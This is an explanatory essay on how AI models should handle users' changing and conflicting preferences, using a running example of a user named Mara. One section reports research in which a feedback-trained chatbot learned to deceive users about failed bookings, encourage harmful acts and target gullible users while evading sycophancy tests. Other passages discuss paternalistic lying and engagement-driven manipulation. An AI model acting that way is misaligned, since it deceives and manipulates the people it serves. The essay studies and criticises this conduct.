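Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could make acceptable trade-offs even if there is no best one. People help friends whose wants change, mostly in ways the friends accept, without a theory of which self should prevail. Societies also make collective decisions, despite mathematical results showing that no voting rule has every desirable property.

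This seems reasonable up to a point, and most of Mara's friends could probably suggest an acceptable rule about bedtimes. But people tolerate a friend's judgment partly because the friend can't do much to change what they want. The assistant in the second half of Alice's story can greatly change what she wants, so if it makes a bad trade-off, it can also make her content with the result.

### Whether trained models act on these incentives

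Bob and Derek are invented, and an incentive in a formula needn't affect how a trained system behaves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for such behavior in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training. The chatbot talked to simulated users, who approved or disapproved, and was then trained further on that feedback. After a few rounds, it had learned several harmful ways of earning approval.

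The chatbot began to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence and who approved of being supported. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, which improved their ratings of the chatbot's later messages. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

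The researchers also tried therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wants, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, often did not reveal the problem. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harmful behavior only slightly but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

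So trained models can act on incentives to influence users, at least simulated ones. Some of these cases resemble Bob's more than others. A chatbot that encourages someone who already wants drugs exploits a want rather than creating one, and one that lies about a booking exploits the user's ignorance. The conversations about smoking come closest, because the chatbot gained by steering users toward an act that changed how they judged it afterward. Williams and colleagues admit that the feedback in that setting was unrealistic. Their experiments show what a model can learn to do for approval, but not how often it would change a real user's lasting preferences.

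Later work has mostly tried to say which changes an AI should respect or cause. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks whether an AI should follow a person's latest moral preferences, earlier ones or some combination. It suggests that a change matters if the later judgments are better formed, but that one might ignore a change that happened because the person had stopped considering all the information. An AI would therefore need to know why someone changed. Mara's assistant knows why she changed, which helps if she was tired at eleven, but helps less if she had lost interest in the guitar.

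*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI may shift a person's preferences. The shift at each step must stay below a maximum, and the sum of all the shifts must stay within a budget. A tight limit would stop an AI from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist overnight, though a looser one might let it do so gradually. The same limit would hold back Diana's trainer, because it measures the size of a change and not whether the change does her any good. The paper acknowledges that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, so designers would still have to judge what is normal.

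*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the lock-in problem from one user to a whole population. It argues that systems that align strongly with people's past preferences will become steadily less aligned as the world around those people changes.

### Conflict at a single moment

All these examples spread the conflict over time, but a person's wants may also conflict at a single moment, such as eleven on Tuesday for Mara. In *The self-unalignment problem*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit and a co-author argue that even then, there may be no single answer to what the person wants. They model a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns the parts' goals into action. "What the person wants" could then mean the output of that process, what the parts want, or what a better process would have produced. Mara may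 have a part that wants the episode, a part that wants sleep and a part that wants nobody to tell her what to do, and the assistant can infer from her request for the episode which parts prevailed.

If the assistant follows the output, it neglects the parts of the person that lost. It may also learn that it can win more approval by changing the balance between the parts, which is an influence incentive inside a single person. In Kulveit's example, someone asks an AI to make her more productive at work. The AI could do so by making her care less about her friends, family and hobbies. This would fulfill her request but go against most of what she cares about.

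If the assistant serves the parts of a person directly, it may override the decision the person actually made. Another user asks for a nice holiday destination for himself and his partner. The AI simulates years of his private deliberation, concludes that he really wants to leave the partner, and books somewhere horrible to cause a breakup. This resembles the worry about extrapolating too far, except that the AI has added no new values and has only simulated him weighing his existing ones for longer.

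A developer could instead train a model to represent the whole person, with all her parts and the process that combines them. Kulveit thinks the result might depend on accidents, such as which values are easiest for the model to represent or compute. He also considers a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. To be Pareto efficient for them, the machine's policy must give more priority over time to the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. If Mara's cautious part is better at forecasting headaches, it would gradually gain control of her evenings. Kulveit finds this somewhat cruel, because a part that predicts badly can still want something worth having.

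Kulveit doubts that Mara could settle the matter by saying how she wants the assistant to treat her conflicting wants, because people's preferences about their preferences conflict too, and there may be many stable ways to reconcile them. This goes further than Frankfurt's account of the unwilling addict, who has a clear view about which desire should win. The assistant can follow such a view if Mara has one on Tuesday night, but if her parts also disagree about which desire should win, any rule she gives it at eleven will come from the same process that has just asked for another episode.

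## The view that satisfied preferences are the wrong measure of success

Mara's preferences conflict from one day to the next and sometimes within a single evening. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends giving up the search for the version of a person's preferences that an AI should satisfy. It argues that an AI should meet the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant, and treat people's preferences as evidence of what they value. If this is right, Mara's assistant could do its job badly even if it granted her every wish, and could do it well even if it disappointed her.

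### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the word "preferentist" for a cluster of four theses, and they think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. The first is that people act roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences. AI researchers often express this with a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(k × E[U(c)])

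P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the value she expects from it, and k measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose Mara stays up late on 80% of evenings, which makes a late night four times as likely as an early one. With k set to 1, the formula implies that she values late nights ln 4, or about 1.4 units, more than early ones, and that her early nights are mistakes. With k set to −1, the formula fits the same evenings equally well, but implies that she values early nights 1.4 units more and usually chooses the worse option.

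Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer models in which people make mistakes because they have limited time and attention. In these models, a choice made after long thought is better evidence of what someone values than a quick one, so Monday's plan would count for more than Tuesday's request.

They also object that a preference only ranks options and doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. People construct their rankings from values such as health, beauty and humor, and sometimes they can't rank every option. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom might find neither better, yet not find them equally good. A utility function can't represent this because it gives every option a number.

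The second thesis is that a rational agent maximizes expected utility, so an advanced AI should too. The usual argument for it is that others could exploit any agent that didn't. Suppose Mara can't rank her teaching job against running a guitar shop. She might swap the job for the shop, then swap the shop for the same job with a longer commute, and end up worse off than when she began. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this without ranking the job against the shop, by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. They add that expected utility theory explains how to pursue a set of preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable.

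An assistant that maximized a total score across everything Mara might ask for would also have an incentive to influence her, since it would gain by steering her toward the requests that scored highest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that can rank different ways of carrying out her requests but doesn't rank one series of requests against another. It would have no reason to influence what she asks for. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

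The third thesis is that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences change and depend on context. They consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because people's values can change even when they learn nothing new.

They also argue that developers don't really follow this thesis. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a model to produce answers like the ones the raters chose. But the raters usually judge which answer is more truthful or less harmful, and they may not want either answer themselves. Developers who say they are aligning a model with preferences are therefore mostly aligning it with standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* accepts this interpretation.

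The fourth thesis is that an AI serving many people should maximize the sum of their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that there is no agreed scale for comparing people's preferences, and that computing the best plan for everyone is intractable. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of AI, so that self-driving cars follow the rules of the road and assistants don't harm others on a user's behalf.

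### A good assistant on Tuesday night

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues only sketch the ideal of a good assistant, because they think society should decide the details. In their sketch, the assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It respects her values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to harm them directly.

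These principles conflict when Mara asks for the episode at eleven on Tuesday. Respect for her autonomy supports playing it, but if her values can take priority over her requests, the assistant may have grounds to refuse. Human assistants' practice suggests an answer. When an employer breaks her own rule about working late, a good assistant normally mentions the rule and then does as she asks, unless she told him beforehand to refuse.

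Mara's assistant could therefore have asked her on Monday why she wanted the early night and what it should do if she changed her mind. On Tuesday it could have reminded her of the class she wanted to be patient with, then played the episode if she still asked for it. On Friday it could have suggested borrowing a guitar for a month before buying one.

This is close to what the assistant in the story did, but the standard for judging it is different. A patient can regret an operation that the surgeon performed well, or be grateful for one performed recklessly. Similarly, Mara's regret doesn't show that her assistant failed, nor would gratitude show that it succeeded. She has a fair complaint if it fell short of the role, for example by hiding something from her.

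People would also agree on a role's standards in advance, for assistants in general, so Mara couldn't rewrite them at eleven to get an episode. The drawback is that she has less say over an assistant that serves only her.

### Wants and the reasons behind them

The philosophical case for this view begins with whether a desire gives a person a reason to act. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, argues that it hardly ever does. Suppose someone would strongly want to learn French if they fully appreciated what it would add to their life. Their reason to learn it is the enjoyment and other benefits of speaking French, and the desire is only a response to those benefits. In *Précis of what we owe to each other*, a summary of his later book, Scanlon describes a desire as a state that involves seeing something else as a reason.

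So when Mara wants to watch the episode, she sees the suspense, or a rest from her day, as a reason to watch. If the episode is dull and she is too tired to follow it, she was mistaken about that reason, and watching may do her no good. The simplest desire theory implies that it does do her good, because she got what she wanted.

Matters of taste are the hardest case for Scanlon. If Mara prefers crime drama to comedy, her preference seems to be the whole reason to play crime drama. Scanlon could answer that the reason is the enjoyment she will get from it, or accept this as one of the rare exceptions. Either way, the assistant should follow her taste in television. His argument matters more when her wants conflict, because it implies that the assistant should compare the reasons for each want, not just how strong each want is.

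Scanlon would replace desires with what he calls rational aims. A person's aims include projects she pursues and ideals she tries to live up to, such as being a good daughter, even if she never consciously adopted them. Success in an aim makes her life better if the aim is worth having. Nobody can pursue everything worthwhile, so it also matters which aims are hers.

He applies this to someone who spends years building a political movement and later joins its opponents. Which group's success would do more for that person's life depends on whether each cause was worthwhile, how much the person put into it and how much they contributed. It isn't crucial that one of the aims is in the past. This gives Mara's assistant steadier guidance than her ranking on a given day, since she has presumably worked for years at being a good teacher, while the guitar interested her for a day. But somebody has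 to judge which aims are worthwhile, a judgment that isn't needed when the measure is whether wants are satisfied.

### People who have learned to want little

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Philosophers call a preference like his adaptive, because it adjusts to what a person can get. Keeping the fox from the grapes frustrates none of his preferences, but only because being kept from them shaped those preferences. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, attributes the change to a process the fox is unaware of, unlike a Buddhist's deliberate effort to give up desires. He also points out that if preferences adapted without limit, any action would satisfy them, so they would give no guidance about what to do.

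In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey separates Elster's charge that adaptive preferences are not autonomous from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's objection that people in bad circumstances can be more satisfied than those circumstances warrant. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for decades. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them. Jayamma accepted this as the way things were, so her lack of complaint is poor evidence that she was treated well.

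Mara has the opposite problem, since she complains about everything. But suppose that after two years of late nights she has stopped seeing her friends and no longer misses them. She now wants only the next series, which the assistant always supplies. She has no regrets and doesn't revise her preferences. Measured by satisfied preferences, this is a complete success, but it may be a worse outcome than the week of quarrels.

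People can adapt their preferences without being worse off, as when someone who can't run after an injury comes to love swimming. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and proposes using the person's own appraisal to distinguish good ones from bad ones. This test protects people from outsiders who think their lives are too small. It helps less when the adaptation is thorough, because the lonelier Mara may also approve of wanting so little.

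Objective-list theories avoid that difficulty because the goods they name count whether or not Mara wants them. If friendship is on the list, then in losing it she has lost something good for her, even though she is content.

Such a list gives only limited support for refusing the episode. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives sleep, money and medicine as examples of things with merely instrumental value. The pleasure of the episode may be good in itself, while the lost sleep matters only because of its effect on her Wednesday. Someone still has to weigh the two, and a list of goods doesn't specify how much each should count.

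Nussbaum's own list, which includes both bodily health and play, consists of capabilities, meaning things a person should be able to do or be. Mara therefore doesn't lack the capability to sleep on a night when she could go to bed but decides not to. Jayamma, by contrast, never had the chance to earn equal pay.

### Recording a value instead of a preference

If preferences are only evidence, an AI needs some way to represent what they are evidence of. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value". A preference ordering records that a person chose A over B, but not whether she acted on a conviction, an addiction or pressure from others. Plain text has the opposite problem, because it places no limits on what can be written. An AI told to be helpful could decide, when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, that helping means giving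 them, refusing or explaining the ideas.

A thick model restricts what can count as a value but leaves open which values people should hold. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people build sentences but not what they say. One such restriction defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Under this definition, acquiring wealth would not count as a value for someone who wants money only for what it can buy.

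They illustrate the method with an earlier study by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a chatbot interviewed people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Recording their answers as preferences would only have divided those who favored abortion from those who opposed it. The chatbot instead asked what they would pay attention to when making such a choice. Some people who first said that the Bible forbids abortion later mentioned whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted and connect the choice to her own faith. People who favored abortion could share those criteria.

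Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen. This is some evidence that people would accept such a method, but it doesn't show that an AI guided by the graph would give better advice, which Edelman and colleagues list as an open question.

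Mara's week might look like this in the two kinds of record. The values are invented, and a real assistant would have to ask her.

| What Mara asks for | Recorded preference | Value she might give when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: bed by eleven | Early night over late night | Having patience left for difficult pupils |
| Tuesday: another episode | Late night over early night | Having part of the day to herself |
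| Friday: a guitar | Guitar over the money | Making something, after a day of managing other people |

The values are compatible, even though the first two preferences contradict each other. An assistant that recorded the values could protect an hour for her at eight o'clock, which might prevent the dispute at eleven. Edelman and colleagues warn that an assistant that maximizes expressed wants will reinforce momentary impulses, including ones people later reject. They also warn that an assistant that guesses at people's "true" values may project its own interpretation onto them.

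The table shows how easily that could happen. Mara may want the episode because she wants to know who the murderer is. That isn't obviously a value in the required sense, and an interviewer who kept asking might lead her to a nobler explanation she had never thought of. If the assistant then discounted her plain curiosity, it would ignore a large share of what makes an evening enjoyable. Edelman and colleagues accept that some preferences have no value behind them, and their method filters those out. That seems sensible for advice about an abortion but too severe for television.

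### When the client's own ideas are too narrow

Mara's values are at least in her own words. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what happens when a person's concepts can't express what would help most. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by the humans who serve them.

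In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease begins killing the colonies, the humans don't know what to do, because they have done only the tasks that ants understand and have never studied the world. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies, and kill them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

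The next three memoirs restrict the humans again, and each time a fungus destroys many colonies. In one, the humans identify the fungus but still perform only their old tasks. In another, they are allowed to tell the ants what they know but not to intervene, and they can't explain infection to an ant. In the last, they may act on their own theories, but only in ways that ants would recognize, so they can lead infected ants away from the others but can't use an antifungal treatment.

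The sixth memoir gives the humans much more freedom, as long as they leave the ant hill exactly as it is. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants, who never learn what a planet is and can never settle one. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer, because ants that could understand physics would be very different creatures. If the Council instead maximized the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would act on its own view of what is good for ants.

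These stories count against preference satisfaction, but they also raise problems for the alternatives. Ants negotiating the norms for a good human would also have left out antifungals, and a record of their values would contain only ant values. An objective standard could do better if the humans could discover it. Conitzer therefore thinks much depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, people could be somewhat more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligent AI, though they would still have to hope that it acted on those facts and that they could live with the result.

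Mara understands sleep, so she is not in the ants' position. Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers have in mind an AI whose superiority over people is far smaller than people's over ants. With enough effort and help, a person could follow such an AI's reasons, and the AI could broaden her ideas before acting on them. His argument becomes more serious if an assistant finds that her life would go better in some way that nobody could explain to her.

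### Who writes the standard

In the seventh memoir, the ants have no seat on the Council. The same worry applies to any list of goods or set of norms, because somebody has to write it. The obvious candidates are the companies that build the models, some of which already publish rules for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those affected to negotiate the standards. When no actual agreement exists, they would accept norms that people would hypothetically agree to. But someone would then have to work out what those people would have agreed to, a role that seems similar to the Council's.

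A better reply is that relying on preferences doesn't avoid the problem. Edelman and colleagues point out that economists who correct preferences for bias or addiction must first decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition, and preferences can't settle that. Preferences also can't settle which day's preferences count, and it is better if people can see the rule for choosing and argue about it.

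Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences as the measure of success, but they distrust negotiation because people with bad values may agree on bad norms. They instead propose a fixed minimum standard, under which an AI should be competent, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. They argue that each requirement can be tested by something other than people's approval, such as whether the AI's forecasts come true. Critics can reply that choosing this standard is itself a value judgment. The standard also doesn't settle whether to play the episode, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success and leave contested goals open as legitimate trade-offs.

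An AI trained only to produce good outcomes would discover that lies can help people. For example, exaggerating how well a treatment works can keep patients taking it. Mara's assistant might learn to get her to bed by telling her that the streaming service was down. Kazeev and Phan call this the mirror image of sycophancy, because it deceives people for their own good rather than to win their approval. They therefore treat honesty as a limit that no benefit can outweigh, which rules out lying to Mara to get her to bed.

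There is little evidence about what standards people would agree on. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed short descriptions, each a few sentences long, of how 1,500 people in 75 countries thought an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

The low percentages don't by themselves show disagreement. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers writing whatever came to mind, and someone who didn't mention politeness may still want it. Two people who independently coded a sample of the answers also agreed only moderately about which values they contained. Better evidence comes from the values that some people requested and others rejected:

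| Value | Share who mentioned it | Of those, in favor | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behavior | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails on what the AI will say or do | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

Even those who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. Of all respondents, 18% objected to an AI that is biased or pushes opinions, and many of these wanted it to leave decisions to the human. Those who wanted this might resist an assistant that put Mara's values ahead of her request, though nobody asked them about such a case.

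Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect disagreement, but think people will find it easier to agree on norms for an assistant than on a ranking of every possible outcome. The answers offer some support for this, since many people asked for a default with exceptions, such as an AI that never sounds human unless the user requests it. People who disagree about human-like machines could all accept that rule. A similar rule for Mara might be that assistants grant late-night requests unless the user has arranged otherwise, which people with very different views about sleep could accept.

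Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also examined 50 conversations between respondents and chatbots. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had chosen the option with the most errors. Two cases prove little, but they illustrate why Kazeev and Phan don't trust users' choices as a guide even to accuracy, the one value that nearly half the respondents asked for.

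### Goods a person never wanted

Suppose a list of what is good for people includes appreciating great music, and Mara's assistant fills her evenings with Bach. She listens politely and feels nothing. Peter Railton thought that an idea of a person's good was intolerably alienated if that good could fail to engage the person at all. Even someone who believes Bach is valuable may doubt that these evenings are good for Mara.

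Scanlon considers a related complaint by the philosopher James Griffin, that objective theories seem to prescribe the same goods for everyone. He answers that people have different needs and enjoy different things, and that success counts only in aims a person actually has. If Mara has never made music one of her aims, she doesn't fail at anything by ignoring Bach. This answer gives her own commitments a large role, so it moves some way back toward the theories Scanlon rejects.

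Others go further and say that something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and she also wants or enjoys it. On this hybrid theory, Mara gains nothing from Bach, and nothing from satisfying a want she has no good reason for. But the contented Mara who no longer misses her friends doesn't want friendship either, so an evening with them would do her no good unless she came to enjoy it. Anyone who thinks she has lost something must accept that a good can matter for a person who doesn't want it, at least for a while.

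An assistant trying to help her could suggest dinner with an old friend, which would respect her freedom and might revive the want. If she says no, a good assistant would probably accept her answer. But an assistant responsible for her good would have to decide how often to ask again, and by then she might be as annoyed with it as she was on Wednesday night.

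## The view that an AI should protect people's ability to form and revise their wants

Mara changed her instructions almost every day that week. This may have been healthy, though under most of the views so far it is a problem for the assistant to solve. People learn what is worth wanting by trying things, being disappointed and trying something else. On this view, an AI harms a person when it weakens her ability to recognize a poor want and form a better one.

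On this view, the contented Mara who no longer misses her friends now looks worst off, because she tries nothing new. In the week of quarrels, she notices that something is wrong and keeps trying to fix it. Someone who cares most about her ability to revise her wants could also excuse what the assistant did on Tuesday, because she can still change her mind after one late night, as her complaints on Wednesday show. After three hundred late nights, she might not be able to.

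### How an obedient assistant can weaken its user

An obedient assistant can do this damage. Suppose a company gives its assistant the goal of getting more users to come back each day. The assistant learns which moments lead people to put the phone down, such as the pause between two episodes, and removes them. It hides nothing, and every user gets what she asked for. The assistant is aligned with the company and with the preferences its users express, yet the users become less able to decide when to stop. People who make this argument in online debates about consumer AI add that the assistant may receive only positive feedback while this happens.

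The user may also approve of every step. Mara might let the assistant choose her series, then answer her friends' messages, then decline invitations it expects to tire her, though she would have rejected the final arrangement at the start. Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about her diet, reached a similar point more quickly. Researchers have begun to look for losses of this kind in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

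The argument is too broad if every convenience counts as damage. Few people can navigate by the stars any more, and most don't miss it. Someone who holds this view has to say which abilities matter, and the best candidate is the ability to reconsider what one wants. A driver who can't read a map but can still decide to go somewhere else has lost less than someone who can no longer think of anywhere else to go.

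### The infant whose every want comes true

Suppose an AI is devoted to satisfying an infant's wants. The infant wants milk, warmth, company and whatever is just out of reach, and the AI supplies them all immediately. If the AI could also stop the infant from aging, it is hard to say what reason it would have to let the child grow up.

None of the infant's wants gives the AI a reason to let it grow up. The infant has no wish to become an adult, because it has no idea what an adult is, and growing up involves years of falling over and being misunderstood. Adding up wants over a whole life may not help, because the adult's wants will exist only if the AI lets the infant grow up. An endless infancy full of satisfied wants could score higher than a life that includes adulthood, as the endless supply of injections did in Parfit's example. Fehige's method, which counts only frustrated wants, favors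 the endless infancy even more clearly. Appealing to what the infant would want if it knew the relevant facts and reasoned well also has a problem, because it would then no longer be an infant.

Yet almost everyone would think that a parent who kept a child an infant forever had done it a terrible wrong. A defender of preference satisfaction can reply that the example uses a crude idea of respect for preferences. People who care about another creature's preferences usually also care about how it develops and makes decisions, and they can leave it alone if they can't tell how to help. This describes decent people fairly, but it means that they protect a process the infant has never heard of and didn't ask for, which is what the view recommends.

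An assistant that managed Mara's bedtime like a parent would be treating her as an infant, which she isn't. The infant example shows only that satisfying wants isn't enough for someone whose ability to form them is still developing. Teenagers are an intermediate case. A sixteen-year-old who could make any wish permanent might commit her life to a philosophy she would otherwise have dropped by twenty. She needs protection from making her wishes irreversible, but refusing all of them would be a poor response.

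### Working toward a value one does not yet have

The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that adults also develop in this way. In a 2018 book, she uses the word "aspiration" for the work of acquiring a value one doesn't yet have. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she doesn't yet love classical music but suspects there is something in it to love. She may promise herself chocolate if she stays awake to the end of a movement. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". The student already understands the appeal of chocolate or a good grade, and these stand in for a better reason she will understand only if the class succeeds.

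An assistant that satisfied this student's momentary wants would turn the symphony off. Mara's guitar may be a similar case. Beginners play badly for months, and discouragement is a normal part of learning to value an instrument, so her loss of interest by Saturday may not mean that her preference had changed or that buying the guitar was a mistake. If the assistant sells the guitar as soon as she stops wanting it, it may prevent her from learning to value it.

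A defender of preference satisfaction can answer that the student does want to become someone who loves music, and that the assistant should satisfy that want. But the student can't say what would satisfy it, because she doesn't yet know what loving music is like and has to keep correcting her idea of it as she learns. If an AI could make her love music by adjusting her brain overnight, she would have the value without having done anything to acquire it. Callard thinks it matters that aspirants bring about the change themselves. Some people will disagree, since she might enjoy the music just as much after the adjustment.

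The assistant also can't use her account to tell whether Mara is aspiring to anything. On Saturday an aspiration and a whim look the same, because either way there is a guitar in the corner of the living room. The assistant could ask Mara which it is, but she may not know.

### Constraints on how preferences change

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran develop a formal version of the view in *Constructive Alignment*. They limit how fast and how far an AI may shift a person's preferences, among other constraints. These constraints are based on the idea that preferences are layered, change over time and take shape partly through interaction. The layers are short-term wants, goals that serve other ends, a person's sense of who she is, and abstract values. On Tuesday night, Mara's short-term want is to watch the episode, her goal is to be in bed by eleven, and she sees herself as a patient teacher.

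The claim about interaction implies that even asking about a preference can affect it. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favored a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the odds were the same.

The model tracks five things at each step:

- x is the state of the world.
- θ is the person's preferences, in all their layers.
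- b is her beliefs about the world.
- a is what the AI does.
- m is how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input.

Together they determine the probabilities of what comes next:

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m)

This model resembles the one by Carroll and colleagues in which an AI can change Bob's preferences. The main differences are that this one adds a variable for beliefs and separates m from a. The company's designers choose m, so the model can distinguish the effects of an autoplay button from the effects of what the AI has learned to recommend.

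The AI estimates the person's well-being over the whole period, counting both objective goods and satisfied preferences, and tries to maximize it. But it may use only policies that meet five constraints, which *Constructive Alignment* calls "meta-preferences". The examples in the last column are about Mara.

| Constraint | What it requires | What it might mean for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of her preferences, added up over time, stays below a limit | Start the series at eight, so that it doesn't compete with sleep |
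| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction with the whole period, judged at its end, stays below a limit | Avoid a term of late nights that she will regret in July |
| Bounded influence | The AI shifts her preferences neither too fast nor too far from a baseline | Don't turn an occasional viewer into a nightly one within a week |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences don't grow on average | Don't tell her she slept well when she didn't |
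| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the AI is about her preferences, the more it keeps her options open | Don't sell the guitar on Saturday |

Suppose the conflict between Mara's layers scores 1 on a school night when the series starts at eleven and 0.2 when it starts at eight, and the total for five school nights may not exceed 3. Starting at eleven every night gives a total of 5, which breaks the limit. Starting at eight gives a total of 1, so the assistant may start the series then.

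But the conflict would also disappear if Mara stopped caring about her pupils. If she no longer missed her friends, she would easily meet the requirement of inner coherence. She would also meet the requirement of reflective endorsement, because it is judged by her preferences at the end. Conspiracy-theorist Bob would meet it for the same reason.

Bounded influence therefore has to provide most of the protection, but it can miss changes that cancel out on average. It compares Mara's expected preferences under the AI's policy with her expected preferences under the baseline. If a policy were equally likely to make her want ten more hours of television a week or ten fewer, the expected shift would be zero, even though the policy was certain to change what she wants.

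Of the five, empowerment is the closest to what proponents of this view want to protect, but it is also the hardest to define. Researchers often measure it by how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next. If Mara can make eight requests and each reliably produces a different result, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the assistant refuses four of them, those four all produce the same result, so she can bring about only five outcomes and her empowerment falls to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. By this measure, the obedient assistant in the thought experiment empowers her more than one that sometimes refuses.

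*Constructive Alignment* therefore says that empowerment must also take account of how the AI affects her beliefs and preferences. If Mara no longer thinks of six of the eight requests, she has lost something, even though all eight would still work. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this loss, leave the limits for the other constraints open, and describe their five constraints as one possible set among others. They suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an assistant Mara uses for years would need stronger guarantees than one she uses once to convert ounces into grams.

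### Four ways to slow a request down

A designer who accepted all this would still have to decide what the assistant should do at eleven on Tuesday and when Mara orders the guitar. The assistant could ask before acting, impose a delay, try a reversible option first, or follow a binding instruction she gave in advance, but each option has a drawback for her.

Asking is the easiest option. On Friday the assistant could ask what Mara hopes to do with the guitar, and she might realize that she needs lessons, or that she only wanted a break from screens. On Tuesday a question achieves less, because she has already dismissed a reminder. Questions also become less effective when there are too many. If she makes forty requests a day and takes ten seconds to confirm each one, she spends nearly seven minutes a day on confirmations, and she will soon stop reading the questions. The wording also affects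 her answer. "Shall I play the next one?" and "Do you want to be tired tomorrow?" are about the same episode but would probably get different answers. An assistant that understood her perfectly could get either answer by choosing the wording.

A delay can change Mara's decision without persuasion. Present bias makes her ask at eleven for a late night that she planned against on Monday. If she has to request it by nine, its pleasure is still in the future, as it was on Monday, so she doesn't ask. With the earlier β of 0.5, a late night with a pleasure of 12 and a discomfort of 10 has a value of 0.5 × (12 − 10) = +1 at nine, so she would still request that one. The delay prevents only the late nights whose discomfort exceeds their pleasure, and the assistant doesn't have to judge which ones those are.

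For this to work, she has to decide before the wait. Suppose the assistant makes her wait for ten minutes at eleven and then asks again. The pleasure is immediate again, so she says yes and gets to bed ten minutes later than she would have without the wait. A pause might still help if the urge fades or she falls asleep. But deciding at nine means she can't accept a good offer that comes later, such as a call at half past ten from a friend who wants to watch the final episode together.

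Trying the reversible option first makes more sense for the guitar. Suppose it costs $300 new and Mara could resell it for $180, while renting one for a month costs $20. If she gives up, buying at once costs her $120 and renting first costs her $20. If she keeps playing, buying at once costs $300 and renting first costs $320. Renting first is cheaper on average if she has more than a one-in-six chance of giving up.

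But a rented guitar is also easier to abandon, and someone trying to become a musician may need one she can't send back. Some experiments suggest that people are less content with choices they can undo. And the assistant can't offer a reversible version of losing a night's sleep. It could offer ten minutes of the episode instead of the whole thing, but she probably wouldn't stop there.

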